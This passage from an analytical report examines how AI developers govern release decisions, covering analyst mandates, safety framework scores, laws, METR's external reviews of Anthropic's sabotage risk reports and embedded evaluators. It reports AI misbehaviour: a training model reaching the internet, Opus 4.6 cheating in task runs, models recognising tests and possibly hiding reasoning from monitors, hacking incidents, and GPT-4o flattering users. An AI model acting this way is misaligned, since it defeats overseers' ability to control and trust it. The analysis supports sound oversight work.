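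The trust gained further powers in April 2026, including a say in outside review of the risk reports and a right to regular briefings. That month, Anthropic also clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit, even when its policy doesn't require it. This clarification protects management's discretion but gives analysts no provision to invoke if management wants to continue.

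Employees have some influence. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff with regular clearance, and people can report possible violations anonymously. Since early 2026 they have also been able to ask informally whether something breaks the policy, which helps an analyst who is worried but not ready to accuse anyone. An outside party checks each year whether the company followed its main procedures.

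### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Its 2025 framework names the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of bodies that might approve the company's response when a model reaches a warning level. A model that has reached a dangerous capability threshold can become generally available only after one of these bodies accepts its safety case. In September 2025 the company extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. A council can resist pressure better than a single analyst, but it is harder to hold any one member responsible for the decision.

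Microsoft's framework from February 2025 assigns the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. They receive the capability assessments and a recommendation, which must include an argument that the model's benefits outweigh its residual risk. Meta's framework from the same month sends the risk assessment to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve the release. xAI's framework from August 2025 assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, which makes clear who should deal with a problem but not who could stop a launch because of it.

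The table covers the three companies with the most detailed published arrangements.

| Decision | Who analyses | Who decides | Who can stop it | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee with the full board | System cards and model reports |
| OpenAI: frontier reinforcement learning | Training team and the writer of the dissent report | Senior reviewers | Any one of those reviewers | Findings from investigations of serious misbehaviour |
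| Anthropic: release | Staff who write the risk reports, with the Responsible Scaling Officer checking compliance | Management | Board or trust, when the case rests on marginal risk | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind: general release at a capability threshold | Evaluation and safety teams | A governance council | The same council | Model cards |

None of these arrangements gives a separate group of analysts the power to stop a release. That power belongs to directors, senior executives or committee members, most of whom depend on someone else to tell them when they should use it.

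### When the analysts have to be involved

Analysts need power over more than releases, because some important decisions come earlier. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was still in training used a misconfigured network setting to get limited access to the internet. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. A unit with power only over releases would have had no say in how OpenAI isolated that model or when training could restart.

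Internal deployment needs the same attention. OpenAI's governance framework covers models used inside the company only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. Stix and colleagues reviewed over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU, and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include more than public or commercial release. They want developers to test for scheming before their own staff start using a model. A company that waits for courts to settle what "deploy" means will make many decisions about internal use before they do.

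Many safety frameworks use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, to trigger reviews. These thresholds direct effort to the most dangerous models. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which brought stronger requirements.

A rule based on thresholds depends on somebody declaring that one has been crossed. Anthropic gave this as one reason for abandoning its earlier policy. Crossing a higher threshold could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to announce it. A change of stage, such as employees starting to use a model, is harder to dispute because everyone can see it, whatever they think of the model's test scores. But a company could gradually give a "research" model more tools and users until it was effectively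 deployed. The mandate should therefore also name changes in permissions, such as access to the internet or to the company's code.

Deadlines matter as much as triggers because either side can get its way by delaying. Builders can deliver the evidence the night before a launch, and analysts can hold up a launch they dislike by never finishing their report. Rules for missed deadlines address both problems. In OpenAI's guidelines, a training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A release could work the same way, with the launch postponed by one day for each day the evidence is late. Once analysts have the evidence, they should have a fixed period to report, after which the decision-maker can proceed without their report.

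### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who is responsible. On each criterion, a framework could score from 0% if it didn't mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher made the first assessment for three of the groups, another did the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores.

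Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 51%.

On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 24%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 11%. Combining the best existing answers would give a score of 75%, which suggests that companies could improve their governance quickly by copying each other. Only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions like pausing development, and it often wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto.

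The criteria describe what older industries took decades to develop, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational, so an 18% score doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires. They graded only the frameworks, and a company could do more or less than it had promised. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. They also gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. The Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind might work better than an officer elsewhere whose role is well documented, but the scores wouldn't show it. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

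The scores are now out of date for some companies. The assessment used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. OpenAI's training vetoes and stage reviews are newer still. The Future of Life Institute published another edition of its AI Safety Index in summer 2026, but that index is based on a wider range of evidence than frameworks, so it doesn't measure whether companies have improved on these 65 criteria. Different evidence can also change how companies rank; earlier editions of the index, for example, placed Google DeepMind above Meta.

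### What laws and voluntary rules require

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice divides responsibility for risk within a company, as described earlier, and requires signatories to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a unit without it can't run its own tests. The commitment also treats openness to challenge as a sign of a healthy risk culture. OpenAI meets its European duties through an Irish subsidiary whose board oversees risk "for EU purposes". That board's influence depends on whether it would keep a model out of Europe after the parent company had approved it.

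California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The company chooses the content, so a framework that promises little is easy to follow. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can cost up to $1 million and that it is legally unclear what counts as one. That maximum equals the cost of one day's delay in the invented example.

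New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach.

President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. The company cited the accord when it announced four outside evaluators, so the accord may have had some effect even though nobody can enforce it.

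The EU code and the two state laws make companies explain their decision process, and the EU code makes them fund it. None of them gives in-house analysts the right to stop a release. Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, a written objection that executives ignored could be important evidence.

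### The case against a veto

The best argument for giving analysts a veto is that managers are most likely to override advice when the pressure to launch is strongest. Thiokol's engineers rightly advised against launching Challenger, and their managers reversed the recommendation in half an hour. With a veto, the engineers could have stopped the launch without having to persuade anyone.

But a veto only lets an analyst approve or block the builders' plan. In the invented example, with a 10% chance of a serious flaw, releasing now has an expected cost of $200 million and withholding the model costs $300 million. An analyst who weighed those costs correctly would approve the release, even though the 30-day test, at $77.5 million, was much better than either option. The analyst could threaten a veto to get the test, but the builders would then treat the analyst's estimates as a bargaining position.

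Whoever holds the veto also has more to lose personally from approving a bad model than from blocking a good one, because a disaster will make them notorious, while few people will notice if a useful model is blocked for a year. Suppose approving a bad release would hurt the analyst twenty times as much as blocking a good one. The analyst would then block any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being bad, however much the public would gain from it.

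Companies also point to competition. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. This is a weaker argument, because it applies to any delay, even one that is clearly worth it. OpenAI paused anyway, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks. Competition does mean that the person deciding needs to consider more than safety, which is a reason to leave the final decision with someone responsible for the whole company.

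A veto may also be less secure than it looks, because a chief executive who can't overrule the analysts has a strong incentive to appoint someone who will never block a release. A weaker power that analysts use regularly could easily do more good.

When a release is irreversible, as when a company publishes a model's weights, the default should be to wait, and no single executive should be able to proceed over the analysts' objection.

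### A mandate for the unit

These arguments support a right to be consulted at every stage, a right to written answers, and a short hold. The company would have to consult the unit before it starts or restarts a large training run, before employees first use a model, before it gives a model significantly wider permissions, and before each outside release. The dissent report in OpenAI's training guidelines is a good template for the written answer, and nothing about it is specific to training.

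Analysts should be able to impose one hold of up to ten working days on each decision. The company should agree beforehand on the permitted reasons: the builders haven't supplied the evidence, the model has changed since testing, a new result contradicts an assumption that decides the ranking, or a serious objection hasn't been answered. The builders should be able to end the hold by fixing the problem. Otherwise, only the chief executive should be able to lift it early, in writing. For a model at the highest risk level, that power should pass to the board's safety committee. For open weights, the hold should last until the committee decides, however long that takes.

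A hold can still be too slow during training, when a model might already be attacking something. The person on duty should be able to stop a run immediately and explain the decision afterwards. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a large developer can build the technical part of such a system.

The company should also keep a record of every override. Each entry should include what the analysts recommended, what the decision-maker chose and why, and what happened over the next six months. The board should see the full record every quarter, and the company should publish at least the number of overrides. In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to the framework within 30 days, but makes no such commitment for cases where leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

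The board shouldn't judge an override only by how the launch turned out. If the analysts correctly estimate a 10% chance of a serious flaw each time, about nine in ten overrides should still end well. The pattern over many decisions is more informative. Frequent overrides followed by few problems suggest that the analysts are too cautious. A record with no overrides needs a closer look, because the executive may be taking good advice, or the analysts may have learned to recommend whatever the executive already wants.

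## Internal and outside review of a developer's own risk report

A record of overrides shows how executives treated the analysts' advice, but whether the advice was right may not be clear for years. Until then, someone other than the analysts has to check the analysis. In 2025, Anthropic tried this by having two groups, one inside the company and one outside, review a report on one of its models.

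### The pilot report

The model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025. Anthropic (2025) assessed its sabotage risk, meaning the risk that the model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The authors left out deliberate misuse by people. They made three main claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially when it has to work alone for more than tens of minutes.
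- On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it might still misbehave in rare cases.

The evidence for the first claim included everyday mistakes, such as getting two-digit arithmetic wrong. For the second, testers gave the model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and checked whether a monitor would notice the harmful one. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it couldn't avoid mentioning the secret task. The testers acknowledged that better prompting might have made it stealthier. The third claim relied largely on an alignment audit, a search for signs that a model has goals its developer didn't intend.

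The report then went through nine routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden back doors in code and poisoned training data for later models. The hardest route to rule out was the model leaking company secrets to harm Anthropic, which was also the furthest from a catastrophe. The report concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and its authors could not agree on a probability. An executive can't calculate an expected cost from "very low", so the report would have been hard to use for comparing release options.

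No release depended on Anthropic's pilot risk report. The company's policy at the time required a case like this only for models above a certain level of skill at AI research, which Opus 4 had not reached. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) calls the exercise practice for later obligations. The lack of a launch deadline probably made everyone more cooperative, so the pilot is weak evidence of how such a review would go under one.

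### The two reviews

Anthropic sent out the main draft of its risk report for review on 20 August 2025. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger reviewed it for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, an internal group that looks for flaws in the company's safety claims. METR, an outside testing organisation, also reviewed it. Both groups received the full text, including technical details about training that Anthropic removed from the public version.

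In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a member of the report team says that the internal reviewers had the same information as the report's authors. The reviewers checked the facts, did their own analysis of many of the results and in effect wrote a critique. They disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion. This is close to what a safety analysis unit would do, except that the reviewers were judging one risk assessment and had no release options to compare.

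METR first sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide a capability. It then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, so it could catch any misrepresentation. Anthropic agreed and asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished its review. That employee's account broadly matched the company's, which is only slightly reassuring.

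The checklist led to the most useful discovery in the review. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. The second claim depended on the reasoning being readable, so Anthropic revised parts of the report.

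METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) still contained three significant objections:

1. Opus 4 might have learned to keep quiet about bad goals without reasoning about it, so the lack of visible plotting proved less than the authors thought.
2. It might also recognise tests without saying so, which would weaken the alignment audit.
3. The authors hadn't explained how hard it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data at Anthropic. If the company took no precautions, a current model might manage it.

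An earlier draft of the review had six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version had three significant issues and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable and earlier models had caused no such trouble.

In reply, Bowman and colleagues said they largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. They published anyway because they thought the subject was urgent. They said the process had substantially changed their list of threats and supported changes to Anthropic's training meant to keep models' reasoning honest and readable.

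All three groups reached the same conclusion, but they relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic had collected, so their agreement is less convincing than agreement among three separate investigations would be. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of the computing power used for the model, and it could not publish the answers to its checklist. With this method, METR would also have had difficulty reviewing a company that set out to deceive it.

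The report covered risk as of the summer. By the time it came out on 28 October, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were outside its scope. Anthropic noted that both models had shown signs of evaluation awareness, an early warning that future models might defeat the methods the reviewers had examined.

### Opus 4.6: a survey and some cheating

Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR's official review began the next day. Anthropic had concluded that the model was below the AI research threshold but said that this was becoming difficult to establish with confidence, so it had promised a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

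METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements with how Anthropic reached that conclusion.

The first was about the alignment audit. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without investigating in depth how often the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the audit had missed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its software and its methods for detecting cheating between the two measurements.

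The second was about what the model could do. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally answered differently. Three had thought it likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up had pressured them. Even a polite follow-up can bias a survey if it goes only to people who gave the unwelcome answer, because any change of mind then moves the total in the same direction. Anthropic could also have questioned some of the other 11.

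METR also recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. A monitor that covers a random 10% of sessions and detects every bad act in them would miss a single act of sabotage 90% of the time. It would catch at least one of ten separate acts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find repeated sabotage but a poor way to prevent one serious act.

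Anthropic revised its report, and METR reviewed the new version in early March and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR now fully agreed that Anthropic's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals. It remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide such goals from the audit. That claim matters because an audit that finds no dangerous goals is weak evidence if the model could have hidden them.

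Anthropic settled some of the other points in private answers to METR. In one, it said that its own tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This left METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained uncaught mistakes.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR accepted this power for the pilot but wants to limit it to redactions in future. Anthropic only had METR reword one minor point. A veto can mislead the public even if a company rarely uses it, because readers don't know how many critical reviews it has blocked. METR was free to tell people that this review was under way, so they would at least have noticed if it never appeared.

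### What a review can do after launch

METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence didn't exist on launch day, so anyone using the same report to decide whether to release the model should have been less confident than METR was in March.

A few weeks without an incident are good evidence against some dangers and almost no evidence against others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that such a flaw would cause a visible incident within a month half the time. After a month without an incident, the chance of a flaw falls to 5.3% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). But if the flaw is a tendency to sabotage things secretly, perhaps only one case in 20 would become visible within a month, and the chance would fall only to 9.5%. METR was reviewing sabotage risk, so it should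 have given those weeks fairly little weight, except as evidence that the model wasn't much more capable than anyone had thought.

A late review can still lead a company to add monitoring, restrict a model that runs on its own servers, or improve its tests for the next model. It can't undo what the model has already done, including during internal use before the launch, and it comes too late to inform the decision whether to publish the model's weights. Customers will also have started to depend on the model, so reviewers may have to show that it is dangerous before anyone will withdraw it, whereas before launch the company would have had to show that it was safe.

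### When Anthropic has to invite outsiders

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, made regular risk reports mandatory and set rules for outside review. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote the pilot, led the rewrite and said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was excited about the move toward external review.

Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must get a full outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it can replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it is part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is redacted that heavily.

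GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. A model could be quite dangerous without meeting it, for example if it were excellent at finding security flaws but mediocre at research. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to close this gap by requesting a public or private review of any risk report, or of particular sections. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewer. The regular briefings the trust receives should give it some idea of when to request a review.

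Anthropic can withhold information from reviewers only when the law or its legal rights require it. Reviewers can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

The timing of outside review is much weaker. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Risk reports come out every three to six months and don't have to coincide with launches. A powerful model that launches just after one report could therefore wait more than six months for its required review, although Anthropic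 would have to publish its own analysis of the model sooner. The policy says the company will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers models including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It puts much more weight on the absence of hidden goals than on the safeguards. Anthropic calls severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but says it would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

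The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. A model can read hundreds of pages in minutes and may well spot contradictions that tired people miss. But Claude is a poor judge of whether Claude models have hidden goals, because a model with such goals would have a reason to approve the report. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR had recommended using several different models, and ideally people too, for important checks.

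### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From mid-August to late October 2026, its staff examined internal data and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

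This affects when Anthropic has to invite outside reviewers, because its policy defines dramatic acceleration as roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI. With an estimate of 1.9 and that interval, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it, but Anthropic makes the official determination. Two weeks after METR's study came out, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. If that part was the AI research threshold, the next risk report that Anthropic heavily redacts will need an outside review.

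Anthropic cut from METR's study much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's notice about the cuts, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* republished in German, says that METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. But METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, increasing the risk METR was worried about. That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a second outside reviewer could still have read them under the same confidentiality terms and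 said whether they supported METR's conclusions.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) attacked METR's independence, mainly because it grew out of a research centre led by a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The article is openly hostile and doesn't show that the connection changed any finding, but its general point about personal ties is fair. METR's need for future access may be a bigger problem, because a company can stop inviting a reviewer who criticises it too often.

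### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. McCandlish has said that METR's study of research speed was separate from this commitment. In September METR also agreed to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems.

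OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, which Mowshowitz describes in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Time or access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
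| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI |

Apollo has the clearest publication terms. It will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are only unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason to respond to the request.

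The other terms are less open. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are often the most advanced. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's help may be very useful to the people training the models, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check.

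Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to OpenAI's Slack, its staff messaging system, and can talk to only some employees. None of the four assessors is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment and asked to analyse internal incidents, but its first assessment covers a single training run.

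Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" OpenAI reportedly fired the three for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, so they have a grievance. The firings could also make other employees more nervous about talking to the assessors.

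OpenAI says that each assessment needs an agreed scope, and that it has to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. A narrow scope can help, because six people with a definite question may learn more in four months than they would by browsing the company's files. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, whereas the Pentagon's testing director can demand any record he or she thinks necessary. An assessor who may look at only one training run can't discover a serious problem in another. The agreements would be much stronger if each assessor could spend, say, a quarter of its time investigating anything it chose.

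### What insiders and outsiders can each do

Like other in-house analysts, internal reviewers can get answers and fixes quickly, but their pay and shares depend on the company. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was finishing its November study. The public usually learns what internal reviewers think only if the company chooses to publish it.

Outside reviewers can disagree in public without risking their jobs. They can also tell readers whether redactions are reasonable, an assurance readers would have little reason to trust from the company itself. METR had used a similar checklist for OpenAI's GPT-5, so it already knew which assumptions tend to matter when it began its review at Anthropic. But outside reviewers see only what they think to ask for, and they can run out of time, as METR did after one interview.

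Reviewers miss even more when they have little contact with the developer. A reviewer working only from Google DeepMind's published safety argument about scheming could notice the circular reasoning described earlier, but couldn't establish how hard the testers had tried to draw out the model's full ability or whether training had taught it to hide its reasoning. METR learned about the training problem at Anthropic only because it could send a follow-up question and the company went back to check.

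A developer should therefore use both internal and outside reviewers, but in a different order from the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6. Internal reviewers should start during training and attach their critique to the release memo. For the most dangerous models, outside reviewers should receive the memo, the critique and the raw evidence at least 30 days before the decision, along with the assumption that most affects the ranking of the options. They should be free to publish their overall conclusion, whatever it is. Much of the review can run alongside the developer's own tests, so it need not delay release by a full month. Anthropic may also have time to try this approach. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could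 keep up.

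## AI release decisions in which safety advice is on record

Developers rarely publish what their safety staff advised before a release. But in a few cases a company, a reporter or a state attorney general has described at least part of the advice. A company knows the most but chooses what to disclose. Reporters can talk to people the company would rather keep quiet, but usually can't name them. A state that sues can demand documents, but its complaint contains accusations that no court has tested.

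### Microsoft and Google, 2022–2023

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new OpenAI models before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The board had no chance to recommend more tests or a smaller trial.

The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had bypassed the board and that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out. Microsoft first denied that the Indian trial had used any OpenAI model, then looked again and confirmed that a small trial had used an early version of what became GPT-4. It said the board hadn't reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

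The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman, that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the missed approval by chance, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. An approval rule does little if people can start without approval and nobody notices. A technical block like the one OpenAI later built for training jobs would have been harder to overlook.

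In March 2023, according to the New York Times, two Google employees who reviewed the company's AI products recommended against launching the chatbot Bard because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their manager, Jen Gennai, reportedly removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai said that because Bard was an experiment, it wasn't the reviewers' job to say whether to proceed. She also said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added further risks to the document.

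Google opened Bard to a waiting list that month and said it had launched Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debate. If so, the advice made the launch smaller. But whoever approved the launch may have read a document that no longer contained the reviewers' conclusion. Gennai could have attached her corrections to the original document instead of editing it.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

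OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the company's preparedness staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks under a new procedure. Some employees told the paper that leaders had set the launch date and sent out invitations to the launch party before testing began. A member of the testing team said the time was compressed but sufficient. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

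The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis finished after GPT-4o's launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. In the system card it published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, just above the threshold for that rating, and "low" in the other categories. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a medium-risk model, so a second week of testing probably wouldn't have stopped the launch. The company still took a risk, because nobody could be sure on launch day that the slower analysis would rate the model no higher than medium.

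Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports that the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it put profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o. The rushed tests covered cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. They weren't designed to show how the chatbot would respond to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation, so more time for the same tests might not have helped.

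On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company's postmortem, which is the main source for what happened. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for flattery, its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

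The company saw this as a choice between launching an update that had scored well and holding it back because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update, withdrew it three days later, and called the launch the wrong decision. It could instead have spent just a few days writing a test for whatever was bothering the testers.

The user trial was a particularly poor check for this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in training. People tend to like flattery, so a model could do well in the trial because it flattered them.

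OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, add tests for flattery, offer volunteers an early trial, and announce even small updates. These changes address the failure well, but OpenAI didn't give the testers any power to stop a launch. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) had described the board committee's power to delay a release as part of its oversight of major releases, but the company considered this update minor.

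### Safeguards before certainty

Later that spring, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's testers couldn't determine whether Opus 4 could give that much help, but they could no longer rule it out. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet.

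Anthropic could release the model under its existing safeguards, release it under stricter ones, or wait for better evidence. In May 2025 it chose the stricter safeguards, which included tighter security for the model's weights and filters that block help with such weapons. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the existing safeguards. Almost everything known about this decision comes from Anthropic.

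The reasoning is sound if the safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they would prevent. Suppose they cost $10 million and would prevent $500 million of expected harm if the model is over the threshold. They are then worth having if there is more than a 2% chance that the model is over it, so the company doesn't need to find out for certain first. Anthropic's choice was also easier because the safeguards were ready. If they had been six months away, Anthropic would have had to choose between a long delay and a release without them.

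In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model indefinitely for additional safety checks, because nobody could take it back after release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. He didn't say who had advised the delay. OpenAI then trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this copy stayed below the company's "High" threshold. The model came out on 5 August, less than four weeks after the postponement. A delay that short was worthwhile for evidence on an irreversible decision.

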